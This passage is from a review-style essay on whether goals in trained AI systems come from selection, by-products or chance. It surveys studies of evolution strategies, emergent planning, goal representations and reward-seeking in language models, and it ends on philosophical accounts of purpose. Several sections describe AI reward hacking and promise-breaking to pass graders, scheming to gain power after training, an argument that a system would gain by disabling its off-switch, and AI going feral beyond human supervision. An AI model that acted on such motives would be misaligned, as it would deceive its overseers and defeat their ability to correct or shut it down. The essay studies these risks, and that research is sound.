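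Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies with only 30 copies per round, on models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights solved 10.0 percent of the puzzles before training and 60.5 percent afterwards. The same model reached at best 20.1 percent with PPO and 32.5 percent with GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Evolution strategies also scored higher on the other six models, even though the researchers searched for good settings separately for each reinforcement learning run and used the same settings for all the evolution runs.

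It is surprising that so few copies are enough. This may be because only a few directions in weight space make much difference to such a task, so noise in the others does little harm. Or it may be because the models had already learned most of the necessary skills in pretraining, which did use gradients.

Researchers have also tried to replace gradients in pretraining. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a small language model that learned to predict text entirely through evolution strategies. It did better than a small conventional model trained by plain gradient descent on batches of the same size. With the largest population, 1,048,576 copies, it took about 180 times as many hours of computing. A population of two did much worse than larger ones. So a process close to selection can apparently build a working language model from a random start, at least on a small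 scale, but it is far less efficient than gradient descent.

### The volume hypothesis

Many different networks can fit the same training data. According to the volume hypothesis, the kind that training finds depends mostly on how much of the space of possible weights each kind occupies. In the simplest version, training gives roughly the same result as drawing weights at random until a network fits the data.

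Suppose two rules both fit the data, and one in $10^{20}$ randomly drawn networks follows the first rule while one in $10^{23}$ follows the second. On this hypothesis, training would find the first rule about 1,000 times as often as the second, without needing to make $10^{20}$ draws.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the idea on small tasks such as distinguishing even handwritten digits from odd ones. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same examples, each from a different random start, and stopped each one once it got all the examples right. They then tested the networks on new images, usually 100, and counted how often each pattern of answers occurred. For comparison, they estimated how often each pattern would occur among randomly drawn networks that fitted the training examples. They couldn't draw enough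 networks to measure this directly, so they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two sets of frequencies agreed closely for several types of network, several datasets and several variants of gradient descent, even though the estimated probabilities of different patterns varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Training mostly found a tiny fraction of the patterns, which were simple and mostly correct. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks do well on new data mainly because simple rules take up so much of the space of weights, and only secondarily because of any special property of gradient descent. The choice of algorithm and the batch size still made small differences.

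Chiang and colleagues coined the name "volume hypothesis", and their 2022 "Guess & Check" experiments, described earlier, gave it some direct support on very simple tasks.

Scherlis and Belrose think the simplest version is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent would need an unrealistically long time to sample evenly from all the networks that fit, and within a small region it reaches some points more often than others for reasons unrelated to volume. They prefer a weaker version that compares whole basins. A basin is the set of all starting points from which training leads to the same region of good networks. When rain falls evenly on hills, each lake collects water in proportion to the area that drains into it. Similarly, training would end twice as often in a basin twice as large, but the basin's size would not determine where in it training stopped.

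They also suggest that the training algorithm can weaken the effect. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, adjusts its steps in a way that may partly undo the advantage of simple rules, which would explain why networks trained with it often do worse on new data. A true natural gradient would take this to an extreme. Mingard and colleagues found good agreement with random sampling for Adam too, so Adam can't undo much of that advantage, at least on small tasks.

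The volume hypothesis therefore leaves chance a limited role. A trained network is improbable almost entirely because it fits the data, and gradient descent achieves that fit without luck. Chance affects which of the fitting networks training reaches, but some of these are much more likely than others.

### Lucky guesses near a trained network

Searching for better weights by random guessing becomes practical after pretraining. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) make up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained language model, each with small random changes to its weights. They score every copy on a small set of problems, keep the best 50 and take a majority vote of those copies' answers to new questions. No copy is made from an earlier successful copy, so the method amounts to one round of selection among random variants.

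The researchers compared this method with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, with the same amount of training computation for each. On tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, with models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, guessing mostly matched or beat the other methods. The comparison somewhat favours guessing, because the guessed models had 50 votes while the reinforcement learning models gave one answer. When the rival methods could also vote over 50 answers, all three reached about 79 percent on Countdown with a model of 7 billion weights. Even the best single guessed model did substantially worse than the vote of 50.

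Gan and Isola explain the success of guessing by the density of improvements around the pretrained weights. If $s(\theta)$ is the model's score, the density for a margin $m$ is

$$\delta(m) = P\big[\,s(\theta + \varepsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\,\big]$$

or the chance that a random change $\varepsilon$ raises the score by at least $m$. In a family of models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, this density rose steadily with size. Small models, in the paper's terms, are in a "needle in a haystack" regime, where almost every random change makes them worse. Large ones are surrounded by a thicket of improvements. Most of these are specialised, so that a copy that is better at mathematics tends to be worse at something else, such as chemistry.

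Part of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the voting copies of one 3-billion-weight model got 86.7 percent right. For 19.0 percent of the problems, the original model had already found the right answer but written it in a form that the automatic checker rejected. For another 12.3 percent, the copies corrected a wrong answer. The random changes therefore improved the model's mathematics, but by less than the total score suggests. Much of the gain from GRPO also came from formatting.

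Without pretraining, guessing left accuracy near zero, whatever the network's size. Guessing also brought no improvement for GPT-2, an early language model with 0.1 billion weights. An experiment in which much simpler networks had to continue curves gives some idea why. Without pretraining, small random changes to the weights hardly altered a network's output. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, such changes made the network continue the same curve in many different ways, some nearly right. A network pretrained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so guessing did not help.

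Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the search on 18 models with a stricter check. They made 300 random changes at each of several sizes, kept the 20 best copies, and tested these on problems not used to choose them. On GSM8K, 12 of the 18 models had copies that still did better than the original. On average, though, only about a fifth of the chosen copies passed. This supports the main finding, but it also shows how easily a copy can seem better than the original because of a lucky score on a few practice problems.

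Their explanation is that the pretrained model already has the skill and needs only a push to use it. To test this, they restricted training on 17 tasks to adding one list of numbers at each layer, the same for every question. Average accuracy rose from 62.0 to 74.6 percent, as high as with a standard method that can treat each question differently. Since the push is always the same, any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the original model. On this account, a random change to the weights succeeds if it happens to push the model in roughly the right direction. In a separate test with nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, random search found the most successes where the range of suitable pushes was widest and none where it was narrowest.

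To find when such skills appear in pretraining, Gröger and colleagues also applied the fixed push to versions of one model saved at different stages of its training. After the model had processed 9 billion words and word pieces, a push could already raise its accuracy at classifying texts from 57 to 86 percent. On science questions, the model did no better than always giving the most common answer until it had processed 105 billion.

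Choosing the best of 5,000 random draws provides only about 12 bits of selection. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that obtaining even a small trained language model by drawing starting weights at random could take 1.2 billion bits. Random draws can supply the last 12 bits because earlier training has supplied the rest. Similarly, a lucky change might turn a pretrained network into a goal-directed planner, but only if pretraining had already built most of one.

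### Selection guided by people

Even where training involves selection, the selection isn't obviously blind, because people choose what to select for. Boudry and Friederich discuss this using "Darwinian spaces", a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. It places each evolving population along several dimensions, such as how faithfully its members copy themselves and how smooth its fitness landscape is. In the clearest cases, variation is plentiful and offspring inherit their characteristics only from their parents. Computer viruses are a marginal case because, although the most infectious ones spread, most computer viruses never mutate. Empires are also marginal, because successful ones grow without producing offspring.

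On this view, AI development is far from the clear cases of blind selection. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, so they make large redesigns instead of small random ones. They also borrow ideas from competitors, whereas an animal can't usually take genes from another species. But Boudry and Friederich consider the most important difference to be that companies decide which systems to develop, copy and release, much as a breeder decides which dogs will have puppies. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication and add that it doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

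Companies choose deliberately between finished systems, but selection within a training run is less deliberate. People choose a score, and a program applies it, perhaps millions of times, without anyone inspecting each change. The process isn't entirely blind, because the score is a criterion that someone wrote down. However, it measures only what a system does on the training tasks. Systems that would behave very differently elsewhere can score equally well, so choosing the score doesn't determine which of them training produces.

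Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a clear example of this gap in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, each about half the time. Alice answered correctly if the question was labelled A and refused if it was labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical.

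The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, with a reward for correct answers and none for using either name. The model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40 to 63 percent, and on the same questions labelled B it fell from 40 percent to zero. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model was getting better at answering questions. The same happened with larger models, including one with 27 billion weights. The experiment shows that a rising score doesn't rule out such a result. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one, because Barzdukas and colleagues planted both characters.

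Boudry and Friederich consider a related objection, that an intelligent system might work out what people are selecting for and hide its real aims. They reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the objection can't explain where the selfishness came from. The case of Alice and Bob doesn't depend on any hidden aim. The model's refusal of questions labelled B was a by-product of selection, because it came along with answering questions labelled A.

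If both characters had earned the same reward, the score could not have favoured either. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in a simple model of this situation with two equally good policies and at least one worse alternative, the ordinary policy gradient keeps increasing the ratio of the initially more common good policy to the other. Under the replicator equation, that ratio would stay the same. A small difference in a network's starting point, which may well be due to luck, can therefore grow into a large difference in how it behaves after training.

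## Whether goals in trained AI systems are selected, by-products or luck

A goal-directed AI system needs machinery for planning and a goal to plan for, and training may produce these in different ways. If planning improves the score but several goals would score equally well, training would select the planning machinery, while the goal could be a by-product or the result of a lucky starting point. Both the machinery and the goal might also be unintended, because engineers choose the score and not what happens inside the network to achieve it.

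### When to expect an inner optimiser

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues tried to work out when training would produce a network that runs its own search. Some tasks don't require search. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that has learned them gains nothing by searching. Search becomes worthwhile when situations vary too much for training to prepare a response to each one.

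They illustrate this with a toy model. Training can supply $P$ bits of optimisation in total, and the network will face $N$ situations that each need a different response. If the network can do $x$ bits of search in whatever situation it meets, and building this ability uses up $f(x)$ of the training's bits, then the optimisation available in each situation is

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Training has to divide its remaining bits among all $N$ situations, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. Suppose each bit of search takes 100 bits of training to build. With 10 situations, an extra bit of search takes 10 bits of preparation away from each, so ready-made responses are better. With 1,000 situations, it takes only a tenth of a bit away from each, so search is better. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications,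 but it leads to the same conclusion as the comparison of reflexes and planning in animals.

Training also tends to favour simple rules, and a search procedure can be simpler than the behaviour it produces. For example, a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, so training with a strong enough preference for short programs might produce a general maze solver from a single maze. People often pursue goals, so a network that learns to predict them by modelling their reasoning might also reuse the same computations to pursue goals itself.

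Some other conditions make inner optimisers less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that much of a search algorithm may have to be present before it helps at all, which would make it hard for gradient descent to reach. The accidental-cluster view relies on this difficulty. A penalty on computing time favours ready-made responses over search, but a memory that lasts from one step to the next makes search easier. Hubinger and colleagues expected inner optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and described the conditions for them as very poorly understood.

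### A network that learned to plan

Some of the best evidence that training can build a planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning for 250 million moves. Nobody had given it a planning algorithm or a separate model of the game. It keeps a memory between moves and runs the same computation three times before each one.

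Researchers already knew that networks of this design solve more levels when they have to wait before their first move. This could be a sign of planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might have the same effect. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for internal plans, which they define as sequences of possible future actions that the network forms, evaluates by their predicted consequences, and uses to choose its moves.

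For each square of the grid, the researchers asked which direction the player would next step onto it from, if at all, and which direction the player would next push a box off it. They then trained linear probes to predict the answers from the 32 numbers that a layer of the network stores for that square. A linear probe only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it is much too simple to solve the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board. The network's internal state therefore contains information about moves it will make much later.

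When the researchers drew these predictions on the grid, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network started with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the network had to stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate during the 15 extra rounds of computation.

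To test whether the routes affect behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. The network normally took the short path. The researchers then added patterns to its stored numbers, putting the one for "never step here" on squares along the short path and the one for the right first step at the start of the long path. The network then solved the level by the long path 90 to 99 percent of the time, depending on which layer they changed. With patterns from untrained probes, it did so only 28 to 34 percent of the time. In a similar test with long and short routes for a box, the figures were 56 to 81 percent with patterns from trained probes and 4 to 32 percent with patterns from untrained ones.

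Bush and colleagues also examined versions of the network saved during the first 50 million moves of training. The more accurately the probes could read a version's plans, the more additional levels it could solve when it had time to think. This supports the claim that the internal plans make thinking time useful. It doesn't directly test whether a half-formed planner already earned more reward, which is the crucial point for the accidental-cluster view. However, the researchers also report evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. Finding planners in all three networks would be surprising if they formed only by luck.

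Selection therefore best explains the Sokoban planner. The game fits the toy model's conditions because each level is new and mistakes can be permanent. Nobody programmed the planner, but the researchers chose a game that rewards looking ahead, so it is unintended only in a weak sense. It is close to an inner optimiser because it represents where boxes will go and searches for ways to get them to targets. However, Bush and colleagues did not find a separate stored objective, and they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

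### Goals in language models

The Sokoban network has the same task in every game, whereas a language model gets a new one with almost every request. One can measure how fully it pursues whatever goal it has been given. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

where $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities. They estimate those abilities from its performance on parts of the task.

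In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is slightly inaccurate. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, so two random ones give 15 cm on average. Goal-directedness is the model's gain over that average, divided by the gain its measuring ability would allow. A model that could reach 16.8 cm but reaches only 16.2 cm scores 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of its ability.

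Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. Much more capable models have since replaced these, so the scores are out of date, but *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents still often stop before producing the number of items requested. In some settings ordinary agents completed none of the tasks, while agents with extra software to track the remaining work completed 25 to 50 percent.

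Failures like these may come from a poor understanding of the situation instead of a weak commitment to the goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) by having GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, find its way through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They used probes to reconstruct the model's rough internal map of each grid. On average, about 58 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched this map. The evidence that the model acts on this map is weak, because simple changes to its internal state did not reliably change its moves.

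In the same experiment, when a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from descriptions of games to associate keys with progress. If so, the attraction is a by-product of learning to predict text, and it interferes slightly with the goal the model was given.

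The causal evidence is stronger in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a Qwen model with 32 billion weights a list of two to four programming tasks to complete in order. In 122 of the model's attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current position, they found a representation of the next task that they could translate into ordinary language. They could read it more than 90 percent of the time three word pieces before the model began writing the relevant code. When they transplanted the representation into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same task there, using different code.

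Sen Sharma and colleagues also investigated how the model keeps to a task over a long passage. A network of this kind has a fixed number of layers and uses up at least one each time it passes information to a later word, so it can't carry a goal forward indefinitely. They propose that the model repeatedly rereads the goal from the request and compares it with the code written so far. When they made a wider set of 250 heads read a different request, the model switched to that request's task about 94 percent of the time. When they replaced the part of the signal that seems to track progress with the same part from a run that had got further, the model skipped ahead as predicted 57 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when they did this to randomly chosen heads.

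Whether such a model has a goal depends partly on the definition. Some philosophers require a single state that lasts until the goal is achieved, which this model doesn't have. Others require only that the goal's content be explicitly represented whenever it causes behaviour, which seems to be true here. On either definition, training has selected a general ability to take up goals, and the request supplies the particular one. This makes the model highly retargetable in Flint's sense, because changing a few words of the request can change its goal.

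Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and all three goals fit its behaviour. Examining its brain doesn't remove the difficulty, because the researchers still have to decide which goals to look for. The transplant experiments still establish that a particular internal state affects what the model does next, whatever one calls that state. But the argument does mean that any finite set of observations, including the record of a training run, will fit more than one goal.

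### Two motives with the same reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe training using what they call the behavioural selection model. In this model, a pattern inside a network gains influence if it causes actions that lead training to reinforce it. Training therefore can't distinguish between motives that cause the same actions.

Suppose that three motives influence a coding assistant, and that an automatic test checks its programs. The share of each motive is how often it determines what the assistant does. If the shares follow the replicator equation for 20 units of time, they change as follows:

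| Motive | Average reward | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the user wants | 0.9 | 20% | 66% |
| Pass the test | 0.9 | 10% | 33% |
| Finish quickly | 0.6 | 70% | 0.6% |

Training has almost eliminated the motive to finish quickly. But the motive to do what the user wants is still twice as common as the motive to pass the test, because every program that satisfied the user also passed the test.

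Now suppose that a user has a faulty test, which only an incorrect program can pass. The two motives lead to different programs, and about a third of the time the assistant will write the incorrect one. If training continues and one test in 100 is faulty in this way, the motive to pass the test earns 0.01 more on average. It becomes as common as the motive to help the user after about 69 more units of time, and ten times as common after 300. A small error in the score can thus decide between motives that otherwise do equally well. (Real networks probably don't contain separate motives with exact shares.)

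In a simple video game, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, which earned the same reward as long as the coin was on the right.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the corresponding motives in language models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its answers. They further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If the model is reward-seeking, the two copies should behave differently.

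The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, a model could finish a programming task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 percent and 9 percent. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap also grew between early and late versions, though not equally in all of them.

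The growing gap suggests that reinforcement learning selected for reward-seeking in this run. In a second experiment, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, which makes it less likely that the gap was due to a lucky feature of the first run. The results don't show how reward-seeking the finished o3 was, since safety training may have changed it. They also don't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, because the definition of reward-seeking covers both.

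OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, have reported an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents behaved purposefully in ways nobody had intended.

### Counting the goals that fit

A system might also do well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Joe Carlsmith calls this scheming in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He estimates about a 25 percent chance of it if ordinary training methods, used on varied, long, real-world tasks, produce a system that is somewhat better than humans, is consistently goal-directed, and understands its own situation.

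One reason for concern is a counting argument. A system with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well until training ends, but its makers intended only a few of the possible goals. If a great many goals fit the training, the argument goes, the system will probably end up with an unintended one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that such counts ignore what training favours. If $w_g$ is how strongly training favours goal $g$, then the probability of that goal is

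$$P(g) = \frac{w_g}{\sum_h w_h}$$

where the sum covers every goal $h$ that fits. Counting goals amounts to giving them all the same weight. If 1,000 goals fit and only one is intended, the intended goal then has a probability of 0.1 percent. But if training favours it a million times as strongly as each of the others, its probability is 99.9 percent.

In Mingard and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, training favoured simple rules, and the networks labelled most new images correctly. Counting the possible labellings and treating them as equally likely gives a badly wrong prediction. There are $2^{100}$ ways to label 100 new images as even or odd, all compatible with perfect answers on the training images, so a trained network would get only about half of the new images right.

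This is a good objection to treating all goals as equally likely, but it doesn't establish that training favours the intended goal. In the digit experiments, the simple rules happened to be mostly correct. For an AI assistant, "get a high score" might be as simple as "help the user", and training with faulty tests would favour getting a high score. Carlsmith himself warns against neglecting "the full power of the selection pressure" on a system's goals. The likelihood of an unintended goal depends on how strongly training favours each goal, which nobody has measured for realistic goals.

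The counting argument is compatible with training having selected the planner. It assumes only that the planner's goal is something like a random draw from the goals that fit the training. Belrose and Pope deny that these goals are equally likely, but a goal that training favours can still be a by-product, and neither selected goals nor by-products have to be what anyone intended.

Scheming comes closest to supporting the accidental-cluster view's claim that a system's goal would be arbitrary. If a schemer always behaves well in training, its score depends almost not at all on its ultimate goal, so training can do little to correct that goal. But a schemer would still need to plan, understand its situation and recognise when it is in training. If those abilities also improve its performance on ordinary tasks, training can select for them. In that case, an arbitrary goal would not be evidence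 that the whole system was improbable.

### Whether AI systems would try to survive

A schemer has to care about what happens after training, which usually includes whether it survives. Zador and LeCun see no reason for AI systems to have an urge to survive or dominate, because these systems were not made by natural selection. Animals that made no effort to stay alive left fewer descendants, but a network can get a perfect score on a translation task without caring about its future.

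Stephen Omohundro gave a different reason for expecting such an urge in 2008. Boudry and Friederich report his argument that survival helps with almost any goal, so AI systems will have a strong drive towards it "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". Suppose a system completes its task 90 percent of the time when left running, but someone switches it off one time in ten, and then it always fails. Overall, it succeeds 81 percent of the time. If it could disable the switch, it would succeed 89 percent of the time, even if doing so lowered its success rate when running by one percentage point. The calculation is the same whether the task is to cure a disease or to make paperclips.

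On this account, the urge to survive is a by-product of having a goal and being able to plan. Zador and LeCun's argument doesn't rule this out. But Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can foresee being switched off and whose goals depend on what happens afterwards. A system whose only goal is to finish the current answer gains nothing from existing after that. A system's goal could also include letting people switch it off, even if that meant less success at its task, though training would have to produce that goal reliably.

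Dan Hendrycks thinks that selection itself will make AI systems selfish, in the sense that they will have traits that expand their influence at people's expense. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others. AI systems differ from one another, companies keep and copy some more than others, and the copies resemble the originals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, gives the example of AI systems that help people develop more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. This counts as selfish even if the systems don't intend it.

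Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks with a comparison to domestication. Even if AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, people may select for docility. Competition between companies doesn't change this by itself, because customers may also prefer obedient systems.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) presents a mathematical model of selection by human reward. It follows a lineage of copies of an AI agent that must choose between two actions, with people rewarding one action in some rounds and the other in the rest. All the copies face the same conditions in a given round, so a lineage whose copies all choose the wrong action dies out. In the simplest case, only copies that took the rewarded action leave further copies. If people reward the first action in a fraction $p$ of rounds, and a fraction $f$ of the copies take it, the lineage's long-run growth per round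 is proportional to

$$f^p (1-f)^{1-p}$$

which is highest when $f = p$. If people reward obedience in nine rounds out of ten and disobedience in the tenth, the most successful lineage will therefore be disobedient a tenth of the time. Selection by people can favour docile systems, as Boudry and Friederich say, but if people reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, selection will preserve some of that too.

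Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that people will no longer choose which AI systems survive if the systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for the resources to do so. Traits that help a system get copied or avoid being switched off would then spread whether or not anyone wanted them.

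## Whether selection without purpose can account for purpose

If AI systems ever went feral, some of them would come to behave as though they wanted more copies of themselves to exist. Whether they would really have that purpose depends on what a purpose is, and the same is true of a hatchling turtle that crawls towards the light. Philosophers and scientists have offered four main accounts of purpose, based on how a system corrects its course, why its parts exist, how well an observer can predict it by assuming goals, and how it keeps itself going. The accounts mostly lead to the same conclusions about ordinary animals, but to different ones about things with an odd history, such as an optimiser that came together by luck.

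### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces to this work a famous short essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). In it, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow ignore what a thing is made of and consider only how it and its surroundings affect each other. They call a thing's behaviour purposeful if one can interpret that behaviour as directed towards a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation to another object or event.

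A clock isn't purposeful in this sense, although its maker had a purpose, because its movement has no final condition. A gun isn't either, since someone can just as well fire it at random. But a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself. It works by negative feedback, which means that the remaining error controls what it does next. Suppose that each correction removes $k$ times the current error $e_t$, so that

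$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t$$

With $k = 0.5$, a torpedo that is 100 metres off course is 50 metres off after one correction and 25 after two. With $k = 2.5$, it is 150 metres off on the other side, then 225 metres off on the first side, and misses. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

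Some purposeful systems also predict. An amoeba only follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting two paths, the target's and the stone's.

"Teleology", the traditional word for explanation by purposes, has a bad reputation in science partly because it seems to make a future event the cause of a present one. Feedback avoids this problem because the error that steers a torpedo exists in the present. Rosenblueth and colleagues could therefore keep the word, which they used to mean purpose controlled by feedback.

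However, their account does not deal well with failure. A cat may wait all afternoon at an empty mouse hole, though no signals from a mouse can be guiding it. And if a wiring fault makes a torpedo turn away from ships, it will avoid them as reliably as a working torpedo finds them. Its makers would call it broken, but judged only by its behaviour, it has the purpose of avoiding ships. Flint's definition of an optimising system leads to the same conclusion, because it is also based only on behaviour.

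The biologist Colin Pittendrigh took up the feedback account in 1958 because he thought his colleagues had become too cautious. They would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. He proposed the word "teleonomic" for systems directed towards an end, so that biologists could describe this directedness without implying that the end was a cause. Ernst Mayr later restricted the word to systems that run on a coded program, such as the one in DNA, and insisted that evolution itself isn't teleonomic.

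The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes how this approach divides the problem in two. Feedback mechanisms explain why an organism's behaviour is directed towards ends, and natural selection explains why organisms have those mechanisms. The division is useful, but calling a system teleonomic doesn't settle whether it really has a purpose.

### Purpose as an effect of selection

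A heart pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound, but only the pumping is its function. The philosopher Larry Wright tried to explain the difference in 1973. On his definition, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on a car because they can clear water from the glass. Similarly, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they throb.

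Wright's definition also covers some things that nobody would say have functions. Christopher Boorse imagined a gas leak in a laboratory that continues because the gas knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. On Wright's definition, knocking out the scientist is the leak's function, because that is why the leak is still there.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by tying biological functions to natural selection. A trait's selected-effect function is the effect for which ancestral versions of the trait were selected, and it explains why the trait is there. The gas leak has no ancestors, so it has no function of this kind. On this account, blind selection gives traits real purposes, not just the appearance of purpose. A heart is for pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals leave descendants, and this purpose doesn't require anyone to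 have intended it.

The account also distinguishes functions from lucky uses, since noses hold up spectacles but didn't evolve to do so. It allows for failure too, since a heart with a hole in its inner wall may pump too little blood to keep a person alive, but is still supposed to pump blood. Robert Cummins proposed a rival view in 1975, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. He accepted that, on this view, a heart that can't circulate enough blood merely lacks that function.

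One objection to Millikan's theory is that William Harvey knew the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin. Millikan replied that she was explaining what functions are, not what people have meant by the word. Another difficulty is that a trait can have several functions over its history. Feathers may have spread first because they attracted mates, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped with flight. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed counting only recent selection.

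The account also does not easily explain abilities that an animal acquires during its life, such as recognising an object that none of its ancestors ever saw. Millikan said these abilities have derived functions, which come from the function of the learning mechanism that produced them. Justin Garson proposed in 2017 that being retained for an effect within one lifetime can play the same role as being reproduced for it.

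Trained neural networks are an awkward case for this account because gradient descent doesn't strictly select between variants. The planning machinery of the Sokoban network may therefore not have a selected-effect function. It does have a function by Wright's looser definition, since the machinery is there because it led to reward.

### Purpose as a pattern that helps prediction

Daniel Dennett thought that whether a system really has goals should depend on whether assuming it has them successfully predicts its behaviour. He described three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the thing's exact composition. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it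 ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

Most people who play against a chess computer have to use the intentional stance. They can't follow its millions of calculations, but they can predict that it will save its queen because it "wants" to win. We can also apply the stance to a lectern and suppose that it wants to stay where it is, but this predicts nothing we didn't already know. Dennett therefore didn't count the lectern as having goals.

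Dennett's view seems to make purpose depend on the observer, as Samengo claims it does. He answered that the patterns exist whether or not anyone uses them. He imagined Martians who can predict the movement of every atom on Earth but have never thought of people as having beliefs or desires. A woman takes a telephone call from her husband and predicts that he will be home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. The Martians can predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but they would be amazed that she could do it from one short call, because they have missed a regularity that is really there.

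This account requires very little, since even the animats with the simplest brains meet its requirements perfectly when they catch small blocks. Dennett regarded having goals as a matter of degree, so he could say that the animat has a goal in a very weak sense. Anyone who thinks a goal has to be an internal representation will find this too generous, but they could still agree with Dennett about everything inside the animat.

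### Purpose as self-maintenance

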